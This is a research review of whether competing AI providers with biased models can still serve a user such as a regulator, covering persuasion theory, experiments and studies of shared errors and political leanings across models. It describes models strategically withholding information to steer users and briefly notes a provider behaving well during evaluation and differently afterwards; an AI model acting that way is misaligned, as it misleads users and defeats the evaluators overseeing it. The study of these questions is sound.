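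Suppose each lawyer plans as if the other did not exist. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because a judge with no information convicts. The defence lawyer reports "innocent" for every innocent defendant and for half of the guilty ones, which is just accurate enough for the judge to acquit. The judge hears both and gets an average payoff of 5/3, the same as from convicting everyone without listening to either lawyer. A correct verdict every time would give 2. Two AI models with fixed, opposite tilts could likewise leave an official no better off than with no advice.

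### Shared bias

The doctor's guarantee weakens if the best treatment for some patients is exercise. The equal mix of the three goals still adds 0.1 for any drug but nothing for exercise, because the companies' preferences for their own drugs cancel while their shared preference for drugs remains. The best choice of c halves this gap, which leaves ε at 0.05. Adding a fourth model, from a company that sells exercise programmes and also values its own product at 0.3, would bring ε back to 0.

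More generally, suppose each provider's goal is the user's goal plus two biases. The first is specific to each provider, and these biases cancel in the right mix. The second is the same for every provider and ranges from 0 to 0.2 depending on what the user does. Since the weights add up to 1, this shared bias keeps its full size in every mix. Setting c to −0.1 centres it, leaving an error between −0.1 and 0.1, so ε is 0.1. The guarantee therefore falls to V* − 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, however many providers there are.

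For example, an official must choose between a strict and a light inspection rule for a region whose soil is equally likely to be corrosive or dry. The providers know which it is, and each values the strict rule at 0.2 more than the official does.

| Soil | Rule | Worth to the official | Worth to each provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrosive | Strict | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Corrosive | Light | 0.30 | 0.30 |
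| Dry | Strict | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Dry | Light | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Every provider prefers the strict rule in both kinds of soil, so every model always recommends it. The official knows this but, without knowing the soil, still does better with the strict rule, which averages 0.525 compared with 0.45 for the light one. Honest advice would give the official 0.6. The official would choose a provider that switched to honest advice, but that provider's average would drop from 0.725 to 0.7, so no provider switches.

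If we add one provider that values the light rule 0.2 more than the official does, it averages 0.525 while the official always picks the strict rule. Honest advice would raise that average to 0.7, so the provider offers honest advice, and the official gets 0.6. The new provider is as biased as the others, but it helps because its bias is in the opposite direction.

The official's loss in this example is 0.075, well below the theorem's worst-case bound of 0.2. The loss would disappear if providers gained something from being picked, since they would then compete to give more honest advice, as long as they didn't collude and the official could tell which advice was better.

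AI drafters could plausibly share biases. For instance, all AI companies may prefer light rules for AI companies, so an official has reason to doubt the guarantee for rules on that subject, even with many suppliers.

### Can random mistakes cancel out?

Providers' goals can also differ by accident. Collina and colleagues suggest that every developer may be aiming at the user's goal and missing it in its own way, because alignment is difficult. If the misses are independent and average out to zero, then an equal mix of enough models will be close to the user's goal. To get an error below ε with probability 1 − δ, the number of models k has to satisfy

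k > (ln(2 × actions × states) − ln δ) / (2ε²).

With ten actions, a hundred states, δ of 0.05 and ε of 0.1, that comes to 530 models. Halving ε to 0.05 raises it to about 2,120. The formula guarantees that this many models is enough for a simple average, and a better-chosen mix may need far fewer. But there are nowhere near 530 separate developers of leading models. The formula also assumes that misses average out to zero, which rules out shared bias. If developers use the same data or copy each other's methods, their misses will probably be in the same direction, and adding models will only bring the average closer to the wrong goal.

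### The experiments

Collina and colleagues first tested whether a mix of models can come closer to a person's judgements than any one of them. For moral judgements, they used 1,000 scenarios from the ETHICS dataset. The "human" was OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, which they told to act as an everyday person with common sense and score each action from 0 to 100. They had a related model rephrase that instruction in 100 ways, which produced 100 simulated agents. For films, they compared 100 agents made in the same way with the average ratings of real people in the MovieLens dataset. They fitted the weights of each mix on part of the data and measured the error on the rest.

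With all 100 agents available, the best mix had a mean squared error about 52% lower than the best single agent's on ETHICS. On MovieLens it was 71% lower if the weights had to add up to 1, and 75% lower if they only had to be non-negative. The guarantee depends on the error rather than its square, and taking square roots gives reductions of about 31% on ETHICS and 46% to 50% on MovieLens. The theorem also uses the largest error over all actions and states, which an average can hide.

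The fitted mixes with free weights used only about 18 of the 100 agents on ETHICS and 26 on MovieLens. Simple averaging did poorly, and on MovieLens it was worse than the best single agent. Averaging 100 independent mistakes would cancel most of the error, so most of the agents probably misjudged films in the same direction, and the fitted weights probably worked by relying on the few that didn't.

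The 100 agents were also prompt variants of one model, as was the "human" on ETHICS. The result shows that a mix of prompt variants can reproduce another variant of the same model, but not whether systems from different developers have biases that cancel out. A second run had similar results with six agents whose instructions differed much more but whose training was still the same. They included a utilitarian philosopher and a legal analyst on ETHICS, and fans of different genres on MovieLens.

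The test on opinion polls used different models and real people. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, had put nearly 1,500 questions from American surveys to nine language models. Collina and colleagues tried to match the answers of 50 random respondents from each of four surveys with a mix of the models' answers. The best mix consistently beat the best single model, and the error generally fell as they added models. This is better evidence than the 100 prompts, although the nine models came from just two companies, AI21 Labs and OpenAI, and are several years old. The models were also only answering questions, not trying to influence anyone.

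A last set of experiments simulated the competition itself, with up to six providers and small tables of made-up or film-based goals. Providers took turns changing their advice until none could gain by changing it again. The researchers also searched for the equilibrium that was worst for the user. The user always did at least as well as the theorem predicts, and usually better. In a few cases the result matched the bound exactly, so the factor of 2 in 2ε can't be improved in general. Going from one provider to two usually helped the user a lot. That is encouraging for a government that can afford only two suppliers, but in tables this small the gain depends heavily on which goals the researchers chose. According to the conference abstract of *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, competition did not always help when the market alignment condition failed.

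The film table has a small shared bias of its own. The average viewer rates *Star Wars* above *The Matrix*, at 0.85 to 0.84. Fans of action, comedy, drama, thrillers and romance all rate *The Matrix* higher, and science fiction fans rate the two equally, so no mix of these six groups puts *Star Wars* first. The average viewer loses only 0.01 as a result, but the groups had looked diverse and still shared a bias.

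### Equilibrium, commitment and the user's judgement

The theorems describe what happens in equilibrium, and AI companies may never get there. Yachbes and Tardos cite earlier work showing that, when several advisers compete, finding an equilibrium or even one adviser's best response is computationally hard in general. Collina and colleagues accept this as a serious limitation. Companies might still approach an equilibrium by trial and error, as the simulated providers did, but those providers could try every option in a small table.

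Experiments with people suggest that competition leads senders to reveal more information, but not all of it. Wu and Ye (2021), in *Competition in Persuasion*, compared one sender with two rivals who revealed information in turn. Together, the two rivals revealed more than the lone sender did, and the person receiving the information earned more. The rivals still did not reveal everything, although the theory predicted that they would.

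The theorems also assume that providers commit to a conversation rule before the user consults them. Collina and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that a company trains a model at great expense and then deploys it with fixed weights, so users can learn how it behaves. But a company can change a model's hidden instructions in minutes. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) raises a related objection: AI advisers usually respond after seeing the relevant facts and cannot bind themselves to a policy that outsiders have verified. Economists call advice without such a commitment "cheap talk."

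Cheap talk conveys limited information even when the adviser's bias is small. In the standard model, the right action is a number between 0 and 1, and the adviser wants the user to choose a number that is higher by a fixed amount. If that amount is 0.01, the adviser can credibly tell the user only which of seven ranges contains the right number. At 0.04 there are four ranges, and at 0.12 there are two, so the user can learn only whether the number is above or below 0.26. These figures are for a single adviser, and competing advisers could reveal more. But *Collective Sampling* (2023) finds that competing advisers reveal less when they can respond to each other over time than when they all fix their rules at the start. Collina and colleagues expect models in which advisers can't commit to a rule in advance to become more relevant as AI agents remember more and change more between conversations.

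Finally, the user has to know how well each model would serve them and draw the right conclusions from what it tells them. Small misjudgements weaken the guarantee but don't remove it. If an official can only be relied on to pick a provider within 0.05 of the best one, a provider that switched to the aligned rule would still be sure to win whenever the official was getting less than V* − 0.1. The same proof then guarantees the official the lower of V* − 0.1 and V* − 2ε. Large or systematic misjudgements are worse, because a provider may offer better advice and still not be picked, and then it has no reason to offer that advice. A provider could also behave well during the evaluation and differently afterwards.

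### Different goals, same knowledge

Economists who studied competing persuaders found that competition can reduce what people learn. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) gives an example in which two companies each sell a drug that works for 20% of patients. Half of the patients always buy whichever drug looks better. The other half buy a drug only if it is more likely than not to work for them. Each company can either let patients find out whether its drug works for them or reveal nothing.

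If neither company reveals anything about its drug, each sells to 25% of patients. If only one does, its sales fall to 20% and its rival's rise to 40%, because patients who learn that its drug won't work for them switch to the other. If both do, each sells to 34%. Whatever its rival does, a company sells more by revealing nothing, so both stay silent. In this case, if they colluded to be open instead of competing, both would sell more and patients would be better informed.

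The outcome changes if each company can also reveal how well its rival's drug works. Each then wants to expose the other, and full disclosure becomes an equilibrium. Gentzkow and Kamenica generalise this. If each adviser can provide on its own any information that all of them could provide together, competition never leaves the user less informed than collusion would. They assume nothing about what the advisers want, so their result only compares competition with collusion. Collina and colleagues do restrict what the advisers want, which lets them reach a stronger result, that the user does nearly as well as with a perfectly aligned model.

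Other economists had reached similarly strong conclusions under narrower assumptions. Ravindran and Cui (2020), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, found that advisers with exactly opposed interests reveal everything under a condition that generally requires the user to have a different best action for every state of the world. Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion*, found that two rivals are enough for full disclosure when the user listens to only one of them. Their result assumes that each adviser has some chance of being perfectly aligned, which the market alignment condition doesn't require. However, *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* identifies settings in which having more advisers makes the user worse off.

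*Emergent Alignment via Competition* assumes that all providers have the same information. This matters for step 1 of the proof, where any provider could have made the same switch. The researchers relaxed the assumption in a follow-up, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026). The guarantee then covers only what the relevant providers all know. If one model knows facts 1 to 8 about a pipeline, the other knows facts 5 to 12, and the facts are independent, the guarantee covers only the benefit to the user of facts 5 to 8.

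Drafters therefore need different goals but much the same knowledge. Training models on different data to make them diverse can be a problem, since it may change their knowledge as well as their goals. An official with two such models may still learn more from both than from either alone, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that competition will reveal information that only one of them has.

### More than one user

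The follow-up mainly covers what happens when several users with different goals consult the same providers. The result depends on whether a provider can treat those users differently. With personalised models, each provider commits to a separate conversation rule for each user, whereas with a common policy it commits to one rule for all users, as with a model that anyone can download or use anonymously.

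The guarantee still holds for personalised models if each provider's goal splits into separate parts for each user, and each user's goal is close to a mix of the providers' parts for that user. The original proof then works for one user at a time, because a provider can give one user better advice without changing what it tells anyone else. The guarantee also still holds when a new user arrives whose goal isn't close to such a mix.

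A common policy can fail completely under the same condition. Suppose the right action is one of 100 options, and two users each get 1 for choosing correctly and 0.05 for doing nothing. Provider A gets ⅓ if user 1 chooses correctly and ⅔ if user 2 does nothing. Provider B's payoffs are the same with the users swapped. If both providers reveal nothing, a blind guess is worth only 0.01 on average, so both users do nothing and each provider gets ⅔. A provider that revealed the answer would reveal it to both users and get only ⅓. So neither reveals it, and each user gets 0.05 instead of 1.

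If the providers can personalise, A tells user 1 and B tells user 2. Each user gets 1, and each provider gets ⅓. Both providers would prefer the common policy, but neither can hold back on its own. Collina and colleagues compare this to a known result that letting shops charge each customer a different price can intensify competition and lower prices.

A common policy can work under the stronger condition that each provider's goal is close to a mix of the users' goals. Providers then prefer to reveal everything if they can, since that is best for every user. If a conversation is too limited for that, a provider can use the first message to ask who the user is and then tailor the rest. But a single new user can break the guarantee for everyone else. In the paper's example, an existing user's result falls from 1 to ⅔ because the provider wants to keep the newcomer uninformed and can only do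 so by keeping both uninformed.

The researchers tested both conditions on the opinion-poll data, with demographic groups as the users. Mixes of more models matched the groups' answers better, but some groups were consistently harder to match. People who called themselves very conservative were always the hardest political group to match. Across all the ways of dividing the population, the hardest groups had errors 5% to 20% above average. An official whose views are unusual among the people who shaped the models may therefore gain less from the same set of drafters.

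The stronger condition was much harder to meet, with errors about 30% to 40% larger. The guarantee for a common policy also depends on each group getting substantial weight from at least one provider. Relying on a single provider multiplied the error in the guarantee by about 7 for the best model and by more than 10,000 for the worst. Even with a factor of 7, an ε of 0.05 would allow a loss of up to 0.7 out of 1. Adding one or two models reduced the multiplier by orders of magnitude, because different models covered different groups.

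## How alike are today's models?

A second AI drafter helps an official most when its biases point in a different direction from the first's, so its value depends on how alike the two systems are. Models can resemble each other in their errors, in their ideas and wording, or in their leanings on contested questions. Suppose two models each draft a pipeline rule. They share an error if both cite the same repealed statute. They share an idea if both propose fixed inspection intervals and neither suggests using sensors instead. They share a leaning if both make the interval shorter than the official wants.

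Shared leanings matter most for drafting, because extra drafts may not correct them. Shared errors and ideas matter too. If one draft cites a repealed statute, an official can easily notice the mistake by comparing it with a draft that doesn't, and an official can't choose an option that no draft contains. But researchers have measured leanings least. Anyone can use public leaderboards to compare the errors of hundreds of models, because each question has a correct answer. Contested questions have no agreed answer, and a model may show its leaning only when it writes at length.

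### The same errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models pick the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. It covered 71 models on 14,042 questions from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, and 349 models on 12,032 questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard. Each Helm question has three wrong answers, so random picks would match a third of the time, but the models' picks matched 60% of the time. On Hugging Face, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 12.7% for random picks.

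Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. On Helm, two models agreed about 13 percentage points more often if each was one standard deviation more accurate than average, but only 2 points more often if they had the same developer. On Hugging Face, where most models are open, the increase was 5 points for accuracy, 7 for a shared developer and 8 for a shared architecture. The accurate models that an agency would most like to buy are therefore among the most likely to make the same mistakes.

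A model's name also doesn't always show which other models it is related to. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the Helm questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that covers right and wrong answers together. It compares the agreement they observe, c_obs, with the agreement they would expect from two independent models of the same accuracy, c_exp:

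κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

A value of 0 means the models agree no more often than independent models would. Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time on questions with four options. If they were independent, both would pick the right answer 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and the same wrong answer 0.2 × 0.2 × ⅓ ≈ 1.3% of the time, so c_exp is about 0.653. If they actually agree 75% of the time, κ is about 0.28. The full version also uses the probability each model gives every option, so two models that split their probability between the same two answers count as similar even if they choose different ones.

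By this measure too, more capable models make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues also found that AI judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. An office that uses one model to shortlist drafts could therefore lose the most unusual ones.

Those leaderboards mostly cover models from 2024 and earlier, but newer results are similar. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had AI models judge which of two answers was better. Errors by leading models from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between different versions of Google's Gemini. Across all six leading models, the average was 0.44. Six judges with that correlation provide about as much evidence as 1.9 independent ones, by the usual formula n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

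The correlation between the errors of a leading model and those of an open-weight one, which anyone can download, was only 0.07. The leading models were more accurate on that test, so the pairs with the most independent errors included a weaker judge. A weaker model could still be worth having as a rival drafter if its drafts include points that the leading models leave out.

A test on Colombian law comes closer to the work of drafting rules. According to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, but at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. Shared errors make it risky for an official to adopt the majority answer, but they are less of a problem for competitive drafting, where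 one good draft is enough if the official can recognise it.

Choosing between drafts doesn't help if every draft is wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that this happens much more often than the average correlation between pairs of models would suggest, even with only one model per provider. Fifteen leading models all failed on 16 of 480 questions in one test and on 6 of 200 in another. These counts are small, so it is uncertain how much more often it happens, but a buyer who looks only at pairs of models could underestimate the risk.

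Models' forecasting errors seem even more alike. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of yes on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The correlations between the models' errors were 0.74, 0.75 and 0.82 for the three pairs. Spiro concludes that the models work as a single oracle with noise. These models are old, and current ones may differ.

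The correlations are also weaker evidence of similarity than they seem. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the outcome is the same for every model. If two forecasters each picked random numbers between 0 and 1 without reading the questions, and half of the questions resolved as yes, their errors would still have a correlation of 0.75. The direction of the errors is better evidence of a shared bias, since all three models overestimated the chance of yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

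Spiro also tested whether the models' biases had spread to people, using 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT. Human forecasts moved towards the forecasts the models would have made, but Spiro found no significant effect after accounting for people's movement towards the correct answer. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so it can't rule one out. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to defer to them, but an official with 20 minutes and no expertise might do so.

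### What would independent models look like?

The random forecasters show why a measure of similarity needs a null model, an assumption about how much independent models would agree. If two models are each right on 80% of questions and their errors are independent, both are right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the questions and both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. They should therefore agree on 0.68 of the questions, if agreement means only that both are right or both are wrong.

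Now suppose that half of the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and that each model gets 60% of the hard ones right. Each is still right 80% of the time overall. They agree on all the easy questions and on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 of the hard ones, or 0.76 overall. The models have nothing in common except the questions, but a null model based only on their accuracy predicts agreement of 0.68, so the calculated excess would be (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25.

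Tempting wrong answers have a similar effect on the measure Kim and colleagues used. Suppose one of three wrong answers accounts for three quarters of all mistakes and the other two account for an eighth each. Two independent models that both make a mistake will then choose the same wrong answer 0.75² + 2 × 0.125² ≈ 59% of the time, almost exactly the figure for Helm.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the Helm and Hugging Face data with a null model from educational testing that allows for item difficulty. The probability that model j gets item i right is Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ), where θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ reflects how easy the item is, aᵢ is how strongly success depends on ability, and Φ turns the result into a probability. They treated each answer option as a separate item, so the method can also account for tempting wrong answers. Much of the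 excess agreement disappeared, and some of it went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

That could mean that models are less alike than the earlier papers suggested. But the method has to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so it can fail to detect that the models are alike. If the pool is ten copies of one model, all ten get each question right or all ten get it wrong. The method will then rate every question as either trivial or nearly impossible, and those ratings will account for the agreement.

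When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, there seemed to be almost no excess agreement. It appeared only as they added other companies' models, which showed that some of the questions weren't hard for every model. They can't tell whether the HELM models are independent or just too uniform for the test to detect it. The Hugging Face models fell into two groups that seemed to match their developers and families better than their strengths in different subjects, so the researchers conclude that there is some real uniformity among them.

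A flexible enough null model can provably explain away any pattern of agreement, so researchers have to decide which causes of agreement to discount and check whether their conclusion changes under other reasonable choices.

For an official choosing between two drafts, though, the cause of a shared mistake may not matter. Even if both drafts contain it because the law is confusing, the official still has no draft without it. The null model becomes important when the official decides what to do next, because another supplier may help if the first two models share a lineage, but probably won't if the question is hard for every model.

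### The same ideas

For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. They turned each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how close the embeddings were, with identical responses scoring 1. The average similarity between responses from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, while random pairs of responses scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When the researchers asked for a metaphor about time, most of the responses called time a river. Some models also used the same phrases, such as "Elevate your iPhone with our" in adverts for phone cases.

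In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated parts of the study with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Responses from the same model to the same request had an average similarity of 0.805, in line with the original result. About 80% of the newer models' metaphors for time included a river, compared with 90% of those from 43 of the original study's models. Schaeffer and colleagues reject the claim that the metaphors formed two clusters, one about rivers and one about weaving. Only 3.3% of the original responses involved weaving, and the other non-river metaphors used many different images.

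They object mainly to the baseline. Any two sensible answers to the same request will share a topic and much of their vocabulary, so they will be closer than answers to different requests. One version of the original paper describes the random pairs as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline, which is a partial concession. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared responses to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8. In the original study, about 61% of pairs did, two to three times the share, so some of the effect remains under the stricter baseline.

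However, the 61% comes from a test of how much single models repeat themselves. For comparisons between different models, the low end of the original range of 0.71 to 0.82 is about equal to the stricter baseline. The evidence that one model repeats its own ideas is therefore stronger than the evidence that different companies' models have converged on the same ones.

Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the hivemind is real, because nobody has compared the models' answers with people's answers to the same requests. People have called time a river since antiquity, so perhaps most people would also choose that metaphor if given the same request. The researchers ran a small pilot with crowdsourced answers but suspected that AI had written most of the answers.

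They also tried asking for more unusual metaphors. The most effective wordings reduced the most common idea's share from 48% to about 35% of the responses they could classify, but didn't significantly increase the number of different ideas. An official might likewise get a less conventional draft by asking for one, though neither study tested regulations.

For drafting, similarity between whole texts is a poor measure. Two pipeline rules should share most of their definitions and legal phrasing, and they can be nearly identical except for the one number the official cares about. Listing the policy options in each draft and counting how many appear in only one would be more useful.

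### The same leanings

Several studies have asked models for their political opinions, but a model that answers a questionnaire neutrally may still take sides when it writes. *IssueBench* (2025) therefore tested eight models from late 2024 on realistic writing tasks about 212 political issues, and measured how many of each model's texts on each issue were supportive, neutral or opposed. The largest average difference between any two models was 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means an identical mix. The clearest exceptions were issues in Chinese politics, on which Alibaba's Qwen was much less critical than the American models.

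On 17 of 20 issues with matching survey data, the models were closer to Democratic voters than to Republican ones. They differed from Democrats on the death penalty, which all the models clearly leaned against while Democrats were almost evenly split. Even a Democratic official could therefore face a bias that all the models share.

Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, used the same approach on newer models before the Swedish election of September 2026. They asked models from six providers to write texts such as policy briefs and speeches about 107 policy proposals, and scored each model's position from −2 (opposed) to +2 (in favour). Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral had similar profiles, each with an average correlation of about 0.8 with the other models. The correlation for OpenAI's GPT was 0.77, but it wrote neutral texts much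 more often. Grok, from xAI, differed most from the others, with an average correlation of 0.63, and took more conservative positions on migration, crime and gender.

| Proposal | Grok | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Introduce a third legal gender | −0.46 | +0.83 |
| Make health and education staff report undocumented migrants | +1.22 | −0.03 |
| Ban burqas and niqabs in public | +1.36 | +0.54 |
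| Allow life sentences for teenagers | +1.07 | +0.36 |

An official who is neutral about a third legal gender could choose between drafts from both sides. On burqas, both scores are positive, so Grok would be less useful to a neutral official who wants a competing draft. Whether the same six models are diverse enough can therefore depend on the rule being drafted.

These scores have two weaknesses. Another AI model classified the texts, and the researchers hadn't yet finished checking its classifications against human judgements. The supposedly neutral prompts also repeated the proposal, for example by asking for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro. That may explain why no model wrote mostly opposing texts on any of the 107 proposals.

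When Bruinsma and colleagues explicitly asked for opposing texts, the models complied at least 97% of the time. An official who knows which side is missing can therefore get it from almost any model, but one who doesn't know has to rely on what the models write by default.

A much larger test seems to show more diversity. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) gave twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI more than 300,000 requests that set two values against each other. At least two models differed significantly in over 220,000 cases, and most of them did in over 70,000. Claude models put more weight on ethical responsibility, Gemini on emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and Grok on efficiency.

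But the researchers designed the requests to force such choices, and rewrote many of them to be more provocative, so the counts don't measure how often models would disagree about ordinary work. Models from the same company also disagreed in tens of thousands of cases. Still, the study shows that models from different providers can have different priorities when a request allows it, and regulations often involve such trade-offs.

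Models sometimes differ more when they were developed in different countries. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on 24 international disputes and other political issues. DeepSeek consistently supported the Chinese government, while the others mostly took the opposite view. This difference helps an official only if the rule concerns something governments disagree about. It doesn't show that a Chinese and an American model would differ about pipeline inspections. The study also found that changing the language of the prompt could shift a model's position more than any other method tested, so results in English may not hold for a ministry that drafts in Arabic or Swedish.

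Some tests of values can't distinguish between models. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), ten leading models chose between values in 3,000 everyday dilemmas. The correlation was at least 0.99 between every pair of models, and also 0.99 between models and people. Almost everyone ranks the values in the same order on this test, so the results are weak evidence about whether models would disagree on a contested rule.

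Perhaps more importantly, *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found that most leading models were closest to the same extreme human value profile, which lay outside the normal range for people. *Are We Aligned?* (2025) found that models also shared a more specific preference. When made to choose, they consistently put safety above both human autonomy and transparency. In the pipeline example, such a preference could push every draft towards more frequent inspection.

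However, a leaning that the models share is a bias only if it differs from what the chooser wants. In the same study, the models' priorities were very close to those of a representative sample of Americans. An official who agrees with that sample would lose little if every model leaned the same way, while one with a different mandate might lose a lot. How diverse the market is depends on who is choosing and what the rule is about, so no study can give a single figure for it.

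### What a buyer would have to measure

A government that wants competing drafts can't assume that models from different companies will differ more than models from the same company. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a model from Google's Gemma family and a large Qwen model made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes did. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) did not find that models from the same family made more similar errors in numerical estimates than models from different families. The government would have to test the models on its own work to see how much they differ.

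The most useful test would be to have each model draft a sample of real rules and then to record where each draft falls relative to what the official wants. A correlation isn't enough. For example, an agency could test three models on five contested choices, setting the official's ideal at 0 each time.

| Model | Choice 1 | Choice 2 | Choice 3 | Choice 4 | Choice 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
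| B | −6 | −5 | −4 | −3 | −2 |
| C | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

A and B make a good pair because their drafts always fall on opposite sides of the official's ideal, even though their correlation is 1. A and C have a correlation of −1, the lowest possible, but their drafts always fall on the same side. The buyer therefore needs to know how often the drafts fall on both sides of the ideal, and on which subjects. For rules with many parts, the buyer would have to check whether some mix of the models' goals comes close to the official's, as the market alignment condition requires.

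This means officials have to write down what they want before they see any drafts, or the first draft may influence the standard. If they disagree, the agency should repeat the analysis for each position.

The agency should also count how often every draft contains the same serious mistake, and how often a workable option appears in only one draft. Collecting several drafts from each model would show how much of the difference between drafts is random variation. Including some models that the agency doesn't plan to buy, and if possible some human drafters, would make it harder to mistake a uniform pool for a diverse one.

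The test has to use the language, instructions and settings that officials will use, since all of these can change what a model writes. It also has to be repeated because, as Bruinsma and colleagues warn, a provider can replace a model while keeping its name. Two models that differed when the agency signed the contract may not differ a year later.

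## Can separate training make models differ where it matters?

If an agency's tests show that its AI drafters lean the same way or miss the same facts, a developer could train another one differently. What to change depends on which part of training caused the shared fault.

To build a language model, developers choose an architecture, the mathematical structure of the network, and train the network to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. This produces a base model, which has most of the finished system's knowledge. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour, partly through example answers and partly through reinforcement learning, in which a grader (a person, a program or another AI model) scores the model's answers and training makes the kinds that score well more common. Many developers also use distillation, training one model on the outputs of another.

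| Stage | What developers often share | What they could keep separate |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Public web archives, Wikipedia, published code | Official records, archives in other languages, their own filtering rules |
| Architecture | The transformer, the design behind most leading models | Other designs, such as state space models |
| Post-training | Published methods, contractors who hire people to write and rate answers | Their own raters, example answers and written principles |
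| Graders | Similar tasks with checkable answers, AI judges from a few model families | Graders with deliberately different priorities |
| Distillation | Answers from the same few leading models | Answers from people or from their own earlier models |

AI systems that write competing drafts need different goals but much the same knowledge, so it matters which stage of training a developer separates. Gaps in a model's knowledge come mostly from the data, while its leanings on policy probably come more from post-training and graders. Separating one stage may therefore do little about a fault that comes from another.

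### Gaps in the data

Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, study how well a developer can protect against shared errors by training several models (k of them) on one dataset. Each model makes yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a bank should lend to an applicant, and is accurate overall. The danger is that all k will get the same applicant wrong. If at least one gets it right, an applicant whom one bank wrongly refuses can go to another, much as an official with one bad draft can use a better one.

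Let q be the chance that a single training run produces a model that is wrong about a particular applicant. If k models learn from k independent datasets, the chance that all of them are wrong is qᵏ. When q is 0.1, that chance is 0.001 for three such models, compared with 0.1 for three copies of one model. For three models trained separately on the same data, it can be anywhere between these figures, depending on what causes the error.

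One cause is chance within training, such as the random numbers a network starts from. Retraining with new random numbers can then help. Cohen and colleagues prove this for learning methods that are stable, meaning that if the dataset changes but the random numbers stay the same, the prediction about the applicant stays the same with probability at least 1 − ρ. When q is below a half, k new runs on one dataset all fail with probability at most (2q + √ρ)ᵏ, for at least a share 1 − √ρ of datasets. If q is 0.1 and ρ is 0.01, three runs all fail at most 2.7% of the time, on at least 90% of datasets. But methods this stable need a lot of data. A developer who only wants a few models with different errors would usually do better to collect k times the data and give each model its own part.

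The other cause is the data. Suppose 1% of qualified applicants belong to an unusual group and nobody from it appears in the shared data. The models have no evidence about the group, so they may all reject every member. Training more models with new random numbers can't supply the missing evidence.

If the group makes up a share p of the population, the probability that n randomly chosen cases include nobody from it is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the group is 1% of the population, 100 cases will miss it about 37% of the time. Getting that probability below 1% takes 459 cases, and getting it below 0.1% takes 688, so each tenfold reduction takes about 229 more. In general, reducing the chance of joint failure to γ can require data in proportion to log(1/γ).

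Cohen and colleagues prove that no learning method can avoid this in the worst case. Their proof uses a rule that accepts exactly one item, hidden at random among many.

1. If the hidden item isn't in the data, the models see only items for which the answer is no.
2. Each model has to be accurate overall, so it can say yes to only a few of the items it hasn't seen.
3. As long as there aren't too many models, all of them together say yes to fewer than half of the unseen items.
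4. The hidden item is equally likely to be any unseen item, so more often than not every model misses it. The only remedy is enough data to make its absence unlikely.

The formula assumes that the data is a random sample, which the web is not. If no operator publishes accident reports for pipelines in permafrost, a developer who collects twice as many web pages may still have none. The developer would need a different source, such as the regulator's files.

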